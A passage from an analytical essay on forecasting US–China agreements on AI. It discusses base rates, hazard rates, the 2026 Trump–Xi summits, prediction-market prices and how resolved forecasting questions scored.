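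The recent record of arms control is less encouraging than the Cold War record. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in under a year, but it replaced a treaty they already knew how to inspect. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. The paper concludes that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers". Forecasters who rely on treaties from 1963 to 1991 are drawing on the most productive years of arms control.

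### Statements and technical commitments

Joint statements and dialogues are much more frequent. Between the Woodside meeting of November 2023 and early December 2026, the two governments produced at least three more on AI, or about one a year: the Lima statement and the dialogues they announced in May and September 2026. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one more within twelve months would be over 60%.

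None of the three commits either country to a particular test, number or technical standard. A forecaster asked about "an AI agreement" can therefore cite a base rate of about one a year, or of zero if an agreement must include such a commitment. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) make the same distinction about the present, arguing that the United States and China are not ready to slow down but have plenty to talk about.

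Analysts disagree about whether the Geneva round achieved anything. The Carnegie Endowment says it "failed to deliver meaningful progress", while *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits it with a later agreement, evidently the Lima statement. A forecaster using this one round to estimate how often official AI talks produce results would get 0% from the first source and 100% from the second.

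Perry World House expects more from agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than from those on most other AI or nuclear subjects. That seems right for statements like the one from Lima.

### A worked case: the shared safety benchmark

The most detailed rationale for any of these questions came from the automated pipeline that wrote Manifold's question on a shared US–China safety benchmark. It published its reasons for estimating a 7% chance, while the market, which had no trades, was still at its opening price of 25%.

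1. *Time.* On 8 April 2026, 632 days remained until the deadline of 31 December 2027, or about 21 months.
2. *Status quo.* The two governments had issued no qualifying statement.
3. *Scope.* Some bilateral readout or vague language about safety was much more likely than a document that met the question's strict criteria.
4. *Reasons for No.* American policy emphasised dominance and competition with China, and shared technical standards have historically been much rarer than general communiqués.
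5. *Reasons for Yes.* Official channels existed, and fear of a catastrophe could lead both governments to settle on a named testing framework late in the period.
6. *Bet check.* A probability of 7% is about 1 in 14, and the pipeline was roughly indifferent between buying Yes at 7 cents and No at 93 cents.

The pipeline sensibly starts from the status quo, narrows the event to what the question requires, and only then considers reasons for a change. Step 3 matters most because it keeps forecasters from substituting a probable event, such as a communiqué, for an improbable one.

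However, none of the first five steps contains a probability, and the sixth, the bet check, adds no evidence. Someone who believes 7% will be indifferent between buying Yes at 7 cents and No at 93, and someone who believes 20% will be indifferent at 20 and 80. The check can show that someone doesn't believe their stated number, but not that the number is right.

A calculation that follows step 3 might look like this, with invented inputs:

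- a 60% chance that the two governments issue some joint document on AI by the deadline;
- a 15% chance that such a document names a specific shared benchmark;
- an 80% chance that a document with a benchmark also meets the rules on endorsement and publication.

The product is 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.80, or 7.2%. Raising the first input to 100% would increase the product only to 12%, while doubling the second to 30% would increase it to 14%. To improve on the 7% estimate, a forecaster should therefore study how often communiqués between rivals contain technical commitments, and spend less time on whether the next summit will go well. The rationale describes such commitments as rare but gives no frequency.

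The 7% estimate also dates from April. The same yearly rate applied to the 391 days left on 5 December 2026 gives 4.4%. The governments have since agreed to exchange best practices for testing models, which makes a joint document more likely, but each would keep its own tests. The shorter time lowers the estimate and the agreement raises it, and a single-digit figure still looks right. Justifying the 25% price would require either that joint documents with named benchmarks be common or strong optimism about the next one.

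### From probabilities to yearly rates

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as hazard rates. If the rate r stays constant, the chance that nothing happens for T years is exp(−rT), so

chance within T years = 1 − exp(−rT), and therefore r = −ln(1 − chance) ÷ T.

In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 9% chance of a US–China limit on frontier development before 2029, which was about 2.55 years away. That implies a rate of 3.7% a year (−ln 0.91 ÷ 2.55 = 0.037), or about one such agreement every 27 years.

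| Forecast | Date read | Years covered | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China limit on frontier AI before 2029 | June 2026 | 2.55 | 9% | 3.7% |
| Verifiable accord limiting AGI by end of 2030 | October 2025 | 5.2 | 5% | 1.0% |
| Both countries party to an AI treaty before 2030 | August 2025 | 4.4 | 16% | 4.0% |
| Same, from 2030 to 2035 | August 2025 | 5 | 16% rising to 25% | 2.3% |
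| Shared safety benchmark by end of 2027 | April 2026 | 1.73 | 7% | 4.2% |
| Enforced moratorium on frontier AGI before 2034 | March 2026 | 7.8 | 23% | 3.4% |

For the fourth row, the forecasters gave an 84% chance of no treaty before 2030 and a 75% chance of none before 2035. If there is none before 2030, the chance of none in the next five years is therefore 0.75 ÷ 0.84 = 0.893, which implies a rate of −ln(0.893) ÷ 5, or 2.3% a year.

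The 9% and 16% forecasts imply almost the same yearly rate and differ mostly because they cover windows of different lengths. The 5% forecast for the AGI accord implies a lower rate. If the 3.7% yearly rate held until the end of 2030, the chance of a limit would be between 15% and 16%, about three times the chance of the accord. The accord's narrower terms probably explain most of that gap.

Annual rates also show whether a forecast is out of date. If forecasters still thought 3.7% a year was right, their 9% forecast from June should have fallen to 7.4% by early December 2026, because six months had passed without a limit. If they still said 9% in December, that would imply 4.6% a year, so they would have become more optimistic without changing their forecast.

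Agreements between governments cluster around summits, changes of government and disasters, so they don't occur at a constant rate. The falling rate in the "party to" forecast suggests that the forecasters expected the best chances to come early, although with only 22 forecasters it could also mean that they didn't think very hard about 2035.

### How the starting date decides the answer

If something has never happened, a forecaster cannot simply divide events by years, since that would give a rate of zero. One simple rule for this case says that if nothing has happened in t years, the chance that it happens in the next T years is

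T ÷ (t + T).

The rule comes from assuming at first that every yearly rate is equally plausible. The chance of t quiet years at rate r is exp(−rt), so each quiet year makes high rates less plausible. Averaging over all rates, weighted by how plausible they remain, gives a chance of t ÷ (t + T) that the next T years will also be quiet. After ten quiet years, the chance of an event in the next ten is 50%.

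For a binding US–China AI agreement before 2031, T in the rule is 4.07 years, counted from early December 2026. The resulting probability depends almost entirely on the date chosen as the start of the waiting period.

- *From November 2023*, when Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, t is 3.06 years, and the rule gives 4.07 ÷ 7.13, or 57%.
- *From January 1979*, when the two countries established diplomatic relations, t is 47.9 years, and the rule gives 4.07 ÷ 52.0, or 8%.

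These two figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 57% is high because the rule starts by treating a rate as high as one treaty every two or three years as plausible, and three years without a treaty are too few to rule that out. Restarting the clock in May 2026, when the presidents agreed on a new dialogue, would give 88%. The rule is not much use with a recent starting date, because it gives a higher probability of a treaty each time the clock restarts with new talks.

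The 1979 figure has the opposite weakness. For most of that time there was no AI worth limiting, and for decades China's nuclear arsenal was too small for Washington to press for a treaty about it. Those years are therefore weak evidence of what the two governments would do about a technology that worries both of them.

These estimates also assume that no comparable agreement has happened since the starting year. For 2023 that holds, because Lima, the dialogues and the alert channel are not binding agreements. For 1979 it holds only if the reference class is restricted to agreements that limit arms. Maloney's account supports it for that class up to December 2024, and the 2026 summits have not changed it. If the 1998 agreement on consultation at sea counts as comparable, the class contains one success and the formula becomes 1 − (t ÷ (t + T))², which gives 15%, almost twice the estimate without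 it.

Running the rule backwards gives the number of quiet years each published forecast corresponds to. The 9% for a limit before 2029 corresponds to about 26 quiet years, the 16% for the "party to" question to about 23, the 7% for the benchmark to 23, and the 23% for the moratorium to 26. The agreement among these four is probably a coincidence, since different people answered questions about different events. Still, all four waits are well away from those counted from either starting date. The 5% for the AGI accord corresponds to 99 quiet years, longer than the People's Republic of China has existed, so forecasters who gave 5% must have had reasons beyond the absence of a deal, such as the difficulty of verification.

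### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasting from similar past cases is called the outside view, and reasoning from the particulars of the case at hand is called the inside view. The argument for starting with the outside view is that it is easy to build a story from particulars. A forecaster who knows about a coming summit, a worried president and a willing adviser can imagine the path to a treaty in detail. Each detail makes that path feel more likely, even though it is another thing that has to go right. Past cases help correct for this because they include the summits that produced no treaty.

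Critics have three main objections.

#### AI moves faster than earlier technologies

On this view, the years diplomats spent on nuclear weapons are a poor guide because governments will not have that long. Faster progress could raise the rate. If the rate doubled from 3.7% a year, the chance of a limit before 2029 would rise from 9% to 17%.

But negotiators have to agree on what to count and how to check it, and AI makes that harder. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear weapons need visible facilities with few other uses. Military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would see a country's military and economic secrets. If Vaynman and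 Volpe are right, the nuclear base rate is too high for AI. They propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, which differs from the treaties that most forecasting questions ask about.

The technical obstacles are smaller than this suggests if governments are willing to give inspectors access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most verification methods need years of research, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. It also finds that one tamper-resistant device for checking what chips are doing could be ready to fit to existing hardware in under two years. All of these findings assume strong political will, which is what the forecasters are being asked about, so they remove a reason for delay but don't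 make an agreement much more likely by themselves.

#### A shock can compress talks

The standard example is 1963. In June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement. In July, they and Britain settled the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days of talks. A forecaster who relied on the slow progress of the previous four years would not have predicted the treaty.

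Those four years mattered, though, because the negotiators already knew each other's positions when the crisis pushed them to finish. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that early in 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a ban covering all nuclear tests came down to the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The Americans wanted about seven and the Soviets offered three. The two sides finished by leaving out the hardest part and signing a treaty that permitted underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. Governments did not conclude a ban on all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force.

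The response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was similar. Within five months, governments had signed one convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on helping them respond, but neither limited what anyone could build. Shocks seem to speed up notification and assistance far more than limits, so a serious AI accident should raise forecasts for an incident hotline considerably more than forecasts for a cap on training runs. Physical inspection, Scher and Thiergart's quickest method, is also the concession that held up the test ban.

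Published forecasts may already allow for shocks. Suppose the chance of a limit is 1% a year without a major AI shock, such a shock has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and a quarter of these shocks lead to a limit. The combined rate is about 1% + 10% × 25%, or 3.5% a year, close to the 3.7% implied by the Metaculus crowd. These inputs are invented, but they show that raising the 9% to account for possible shocks could count them twice.

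#### Two states are enough

A limit on AI might need only two governments to agree, rather than the dozens a worldwide treaty needs. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty that restricts development only when models come close to posing global threats, and predicts that once China and the United States lead, "the rest of the world will follow". Fewer parties should mean fewer vetoes, which is a good reason not to use the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons as the reference class.

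The number of parties explains little about the lead times in the table, however. SALT I and START I both had two, and one took more than three times as long as the other. Two rivals need terms that both will accept. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to bring about a mutual deal. The United States could instead offer something, such as access to American chips, but the Carnegie Endowment says Washington should reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024.

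Missile launch notices are a useful test of the argument because they too need only two governments and require very little of either. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009, and in September 2024 it voluntarily warned the United States before a test over the Pacific. Two months later the United States gave China notice of a launch of its own. Maloney treats these notices as groundwork for an agreement between the two countries, but they still had none in December 2024, 36 years after the Soviet deal.

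## How forecasts fared at the three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Each time, at least one of the two governments announced something about AI. None of the announcements limits what either country may build, as most people who published expectations beforehand had predicted. Their predictions about the smaller agreements the governments did reach were less accurate. The one market with a well-recorded price on such an agreement was least accurate several days after the Beijing summit ended.

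### Beijing, 14–15 May

An announcement of talks was already plausible before the summit. About a week beforehand, Aesop Academy (2026) reported that both governments were moving to set up a formal AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent apparently leading for the United States. China had not named a counterpart, though its vice finance minister, Liao Min, had joined the preliminary discussions.

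Specialists expected little beyond talks. On 12 May Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. Xiao instead recommended narrower steps, namely technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, exercises that rehearse AI-related risks, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects this and similar views. Xiao was giving advice rather than a forecast, but in September the two governments did agree to a channel for AI incidents. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted an expert who saw the best outcome as a tacit extension of the trade truce, plus some deals on agriculture, aerospace and investment, and did not include AI.

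On 11 May Polymarket opened seven contracts on what Trump or his administration would announce by 22 May. One was on a US–China AI safety channel, and under the rules described earlier, even a dialogue on AI governance could count. When Struct recorded this contract on 13 May, it had 11 trades worth $72, and the price of Yes had ranged from 38 to 65 cents.

Those 11 trades were the two sides of five deals. In the first four, Yes cost 65 or 62 cents. In the fifth, someone who had bought Yes at 62 cents a couple of hours earlier bought No, also at 62 cents, which put Yes at 38. The 24-point fall therefore came from one person switching from Yes to No with about $12.

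Traders put far more money on other parts of the summit. At about the same time, Struct showed $4,770 traded on whether China would announce a Boeing purchase, with Yes at 82%. It showed $95,900 on whether the presidents would hug and $1.64 million on whether they would kiss.

The official American account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), came out on 17 May. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but does not mention AI. Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to adopt them while competing. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces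 both interviews.

By about 18 May the AI contract had fallen to 8%, on $11,807 of trading. The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs covered the news.

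After the deadline, Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a page that tracks Polymarket prices, showed the contract at 100 cents, up from about 6, with no further trading. This is consistent with a Yes resolution, but it is a price, not a published ruling. Yes is also defensible under the rules, which made official American information the main source but also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting". Bessent's remarks and an announcement from Beijing that Washington did not contradict would be enough on a generous reading, though a strict reader could have argued for No because negotiations alone did not count.

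The table gives the prices of all seven contracts before and after the talks, from Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit*, and the last prices Orrery showed.

| Announced by 22 May | About 13 May | Traded by then | About 18 May | Traded by then | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff reduction on China | 72% | $6,694 | 10% | $55,461 | 0¢ |
| Relief from AI export restrictions | 49% | $2,685 | 10% | $19,645 | 0¢ |
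| AI safety channel | 47% | $151 | 8% | $11,807 | 100¢ |
| Board of Trade | 47% | $724 | 100% | – | 100¢ |
| Release of detained Americans | 27% | $679 | 6% | $5,542 | 0¢ |
| Halt to Taiwan arms sales | 9% | $1,633 | 3% | $24,090 | 100¢ |
| New sanctions | 4% | $1,667 | 3% | $33,846 | 0¢ |

More trading did not make the prices more accurate. Before the summit, the tariff contract had the most money in it and the highest price, but it ended at zero. According to Huld's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, the summit did not even extend the October 2025 tariff truce. The AI contract's price was closer to the outcome at 47%, when $151 had been traded, than at 8%, when nearly eighty times as much had been traded.

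On 18 May six contracts were priced at 10 cents or less, and two of them ended at 100 cents. If the six prices had been accurate and the events independent, two or more would have come true only about 5% of the time. This is only one summit, and the events were not really independent. Still, the result is the opposite of the usual error in political markets described above, where contracts on unlikely events are priced too high.

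The traders had probably read too much into the American fact sheet. The AI contract required both that the governments had agreed on a dialogue and that an acceptable announcement would follow within four days. A trader who was 90% sure of the agreement would have had to put the chance of the announcement at about 9% to justify the price of 8%. That seems far too low, since the treasury secretary was already describing the talks on television. The Boeing contract was probably priced too high, because the order was on the White House's list but the contract required a Chinese announcement.

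Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. A forecaster following an AI dialogue therefore needs to read both accounts before treating its omission from one as a No.

Bessent indicated that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have been mid-July at the latest. On 21 July Reuters was still describing the dialogue as planned, according to Asia Times (2026). His forecast was one of the few by an official that gave a date, and it was wrong. The Beijing summit gave no reason to expect a treaty sooner, since the Chinese announcement did not even specify what the talks would cover.

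### Washington, 24–25 September

AI was much higher on the agenda in September. Ten days before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top. The full title also includes advice not to count the two leaders out, so no outcome could have proved it wrong.

Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* for TIME, was a little more definite, writing that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that there might be an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. That describes what happened quite well, but it would also have been consistent with no agreement at all, because "might" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance.

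The boldest forecast came from a former Trump administration official whom Politico quoted on 23 September. "There isn't a deal to be had on AI," the official said, and doubted that there ever would be (Goddard, 2026, *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*). Two days later the White House announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The official was right if "deal" meant limits on AI, but wrong if it meant any agreement on AI. The first reading is fairer because the Politico report was about a "grand bargain", but a forecasting platform would have had to define "deal" beforehand.

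An argument made between the two summits was more informative about the form an agreement would take. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that political will is not enough without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Without them, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The governments did announce a channel, which is consistent with the argument, but the dialogue might still become a process.

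In July, Sheehan (2026) had also recommended a modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

Prediction markets offer little evidence about AI expectations for the September meeting. Two days before Xi arrived, *Trump-Xi Meeting Prediction Market Odds At 2%* (Francis, 2026) reported a Polymarket price tied to the summit, but that market was about an endorsement on Taiwan. The Metaculus question on limiting frontier AI development is a better guide to forecasters' expectations. At the yearly rate implied by its 9% forecast in June, the chance of a limit in the following six months, which included the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, was under 2%.

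Unlike in May, both governments published their own wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which came out about a day apart and match almost sentence for sentence, with a few differences:

- *Name.* The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue".
- *Date.* The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.
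- *Incidents.* The new communication channel was for "SI incidents" in one text and "AI incidents" in the other.

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. China's text didn't include the term. Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general and wants all American government documents to use it, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

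This causes problems for people who write forecasting questions. A question that resolves Yes if both governments sign something on "superintelligence", meant as AI far beyond human ability, could now resolve Yes on an agreement about chatbots. A question that requires an American text on "artificial intelligence" could resolve No only because the text uses a different term. The two texts also differ on dates, so a forecaster judging whether the dialogue would meet before 1 November would have thought it possible from the American text and very unlikely from the Chinese one.

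The agreement had little substance, as a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" obliges neither side to act. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Even a successful dialogue would have to deal with the competition that analysts stressed in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

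Forecasters interested in dialogues could still learn that the two governments can publish closely matching statements at nearly the same time. Manifold's question on a shared safety benchmark accepts such a pair of statements in place of a joint document, so its publication rules are less of an obstacle than they looked in April, though the requirement for a named benchmark remains the main difficulty.

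Second, the new bodies take months to start. The presidents chartered the Board of Trade in mid-May, and it began operating four months later, in the week of the September summit. If the incident channel took as long, it would open in late January 2027. One case is a poor base rate, but in November EconoTimes described the governments as still developing the channel. Forecasts of whether it will be working by the end of 2026 should lean towards No.

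The September meeting was weak evidence for or against a future treaty. A worried public, AI company leaders asking for a slower pace, and AI's place at the top of the agenda might have produced a limit, but the governments chose a dialogue. Still, few treaties come out of the first summit at which their subject is prominent, and the treaties in the earlier table took 2.5 to 9 years of talks.

### Shenzhen, November

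The September texts were in effect an unusually authoritative forecast for November, because the two governments making it controlled the outcome. Prokerala took the promised exchange to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Neither text specified who had to take part. The promise was easy to keep if a conversation between the two presidents counted, but talk at a summit would not be enough if it meant a meeting of official delegations like the one in Geneva in 2024.

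Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

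The Chinese phrase was the most predictable part. Xi had already said in Washington two months earlier that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, so his talk of joint guardrails was the larger change of tone, though he had said something similar in May, when he wanted "some guardrails" but found them hard to reconcile with competition.

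Bessent's claim would matter most if a text supported it. The Lima statement of 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while an agreement on military decisions in general would also cover areas such as drones and targeting. In May Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, had proposed building on Lima by bringing in other nuclear powers and by working out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk, but Bessent described neither step. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it would include a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds.

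A question on this agreement might well resolve Yes under the rules of the May contract, because a cabinet member announced the agreement definitively and the rules required no text. But it would resolve No under the rules of the Manifold benchmark question, which require official sites in both countries to publish the commitment. Forecasters who agreed on every fact about Shenzhen could therefore have been right to give 80% to one question and 2% to the other.

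A dispute earlier in the year gives some idea of how a market would treat an unsupported spoken claim. Polymarket users had traded about $12 million on whether Trump would talk to Xi in March. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, he said he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes the dispute.

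The price of Yes rose to 96.5% on 29 March without any new reports of a conversation, apparently because someone with about 10% of the votes on the outcome had announced a Yes vote in an online chat. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No. Two of the No voters had also bet on No.

The president's account of his own conversation did not settle that market. By that standard, Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed should not settle one either, although the May contract apparently resolved Yes on evidence not much more formal. The difference may be that the confirmation in May came from China, which had less reason to exaggerate an American concession. A forecaster can allow for this by asking which government would have to confirm an agreement and how often it confirms such things in writing. It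 seems reasonable to discount claims made only by American officials by half or more.

### What the three meetings change

The September announcements also included plans for a fourth meeting in 2026, at a summit in the United States, where the G20 countries are due to gather. The earlier three give a rough forecast for it. A common rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives

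(successes + 1) ÷ (meetings + 2).

All three meetings produced new official language on AI, so Laplace's rule of succession gives an 80% chance (4 ÷ 5) that the fourth will too. Both governments published matching texts only after the Washington meeting, which gives a 40% chance (2 ÷ 5) of matching texts from the fourth. Both figures are probably a little high, because the fourth meeting is on the margins of a large summit and only weeks after Shenzhen.

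For a binding limit, the same rule gives 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, which is absurdly high because three meetings are too few to show how rare a limit is. The Metaculus rate of 3.7% a year, spread over four meetings, gives just under 1% per meeting. At that rate, one would expect three meetings to pass without a limit.

Whether the dialogue and the channel make a limit before 2029 more likely depends on how often such things appear when no limit follows. The June forecast of 9% already took account of Beijing. By December it should have fallen to 7.4%, as worked out above. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that governments on their way to a limit would have produced something like the Washington and Shenzhen results 95% of the time, and governments not on their way to one would have done so 70% of the time. The updated chance is

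(0.074 × 0.95) ÷ (0.074 × 0.95 + 0.926 × 0.70) ≈ 9.8%.

The autumn's diplomacy would then roughly cancel the effect of six months passing. But if rivals that never agree to limits hold dialogues just as often, as the record since 2023 suggests, the estimate stays near 7%. A forecaster who doubled the chance of a treaty on hearing of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would have had to believe that such dialogues are less than half as common between governments that never reach a limit as between those that do.

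## How closed questions resolved, and what the record shows

Nearly every closed question about an AI agreement or limit has resolved No. The most important exception is the May 2026 contract on a US–China safety channel. On Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site, the crowd usually put the chance of a Yes at about 1% by the end. Those forecasts were accurate, but answering "no" to every question would have done slightly better.

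### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast on a question that resolves No scores 0.05², or 0.0025.

| Forecast | Score if the answer is No | Score if the answer is Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
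| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who said 1% beats one who said 5% by only 0.0024 in Brier score when a question resolves No, but loses by 0.0776 when it resolves Yes. It takes 33 questions resolving No to make up that loss.

### Talks, treaties and limits

The 2022 question about a US–China dialogue on emerging technologies resolved No, and the scores on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's page confirm it. The page lists relative Brier scores, which compare each participant with the others (negative is better), and the best of the 80 participants scored only −0.005. If the answer had been Yes, the crowd's 1% forecast would have earned almost the worst possible score, and anyone who had forecast 5% would have beaten it by far more than 0.005.

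The Metaculus crowd gave a 1% chance to a treaty binding the US and China by the start of 2025, and that question also resolved No. The crowd gave the same 1% chance to the two governments signing such a treaty by that date, and they did not sign one.

Two Metaculus questions about American limits also resolved No. The first asked about a US cap on total compute before 2026. The Metaculus crowd put the chance at 0.1% while the question was open, and a Manifold copy with 15 traders stood at 1.5%. The second, *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), drew 48 forecasters, who put the chance at 1% by the end of 2024. Washington could have imposed either measure alone.

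The six-month training pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter requested in March 2023 never happened. When the six months ended, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that Anthony Aguirre, a founder of both the institute and Metaculus, was now talking about "slowing down" AI development. He was also hopeful that American legislation would pass in 2024.

The letter had suggested that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* had a deadline of 1 January 2025, drew 80 traders and resolved No. Its price was 5% at one point, according to a list beside Manifold's *Will the US implement a policy for rapid shutdown of large compute*. The same list showed a 19% chance that the United States or China would enact a moratorium "of any kind" on training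 large language models by the end of 2024. An American moratorium would normally have been a legal restriction, so the two prices implied at least a 14% chance that China would enact one. Neither country enacted a moratorium, and the implied chance for China seems far too high.

Some of the highest probabilities came from markets that hardly anyone traded. Manifold's *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* stood at 29%, with nine traders and 133 mana of volume. A Yes required signatures from states with at least half of the world's population. One trader listed the populations of China, India, the EU, the United States and Russia, which total about 3.7 billion, less than half of the world's population. There was also no treaty text to sign. A year and a half after the deadline, 128 countries agreed in Geneva on a non-binding framework for autonomous weapons,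 according to OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

Two events with low odds on Manifold did not happen by their deadlines. A global AI watchdog in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, had an 8% chance of being set up by 1 January 2026, according to a list beside *Which country or union will be the first to open a national*. Another Manifold list showed a 1% chance that China would accept voluntary compute caps by the end of 2025.

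### Summit declarations and company pledges

Questions about summit declarations are hard to score even when everyone knows what happened. In Manifold's *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety*, ten traders gave a 56% chance that the Paris summit of February 2025 would weaken commitments on AI safety. The question would resolve Yes if the summit cancelled or denied at least as many commitments as it added. If it secured no commitments, the question would also resolve Yes unless the most-read mainstream article about the summit described work on existential risk positively or neutrally.

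CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. A judge could count the declaration as a new commitment or count the two refusals as a failure to commit, and whether the traders' 56% was right depends on that choice.

Company pledges are easier to count, but forecasters greatly overestimated them on one question. *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to* (Anthony, 2018) asked Metaculus users how many leading companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six companies to make the promise, and two did.

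In a later question, *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, RyanBeck (2023) asked how many of the developers that had published safety policies before the 2023 UK summit would express an intent to follow the G7's code of conduct before 2025. The answer "1" resolved Yes, and "4" and "5" resolved No.

### Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons

Metaculus had four parallel questions on whether nuclear-armed states would affirm, by 2024, that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons.

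- *United States.* Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021) stood at 78%, with 41 forecasters, and resolved Yes in October 2022.
- *China.* Metaculus' *By 2024, will China clearly and publicly affirm that decisions to authorize* (2021) ended at 1%, with 78 forecasters, and resolved No.
- *Russia.* Metaculus' *By 2024, will Russia clearly and publicly affirm that decisions to authorize* also ended at 1% and resolved No, with 79 forecasters.
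- *Anyone else.* Metaculus' *By 2024, will a nuclear-armed state other than the US* drew 77 forecasters and resolved No.

The answer for other states is hard to reconcile with the answer for the United States. The American review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, Britain and France had joined the United States in promising, in nearly the same words, to "maintain human control and involvement" for all such actions. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes both texts. Metaculus' criteria may explain the different outcomes, since the question about other states required a promise that "only" humans would decide, which is stronger than human control. But the American text doesn't include "only" either. A forecaster who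 knew about the British and French promise could reasonably have expected the question about other states to resolve Yes.

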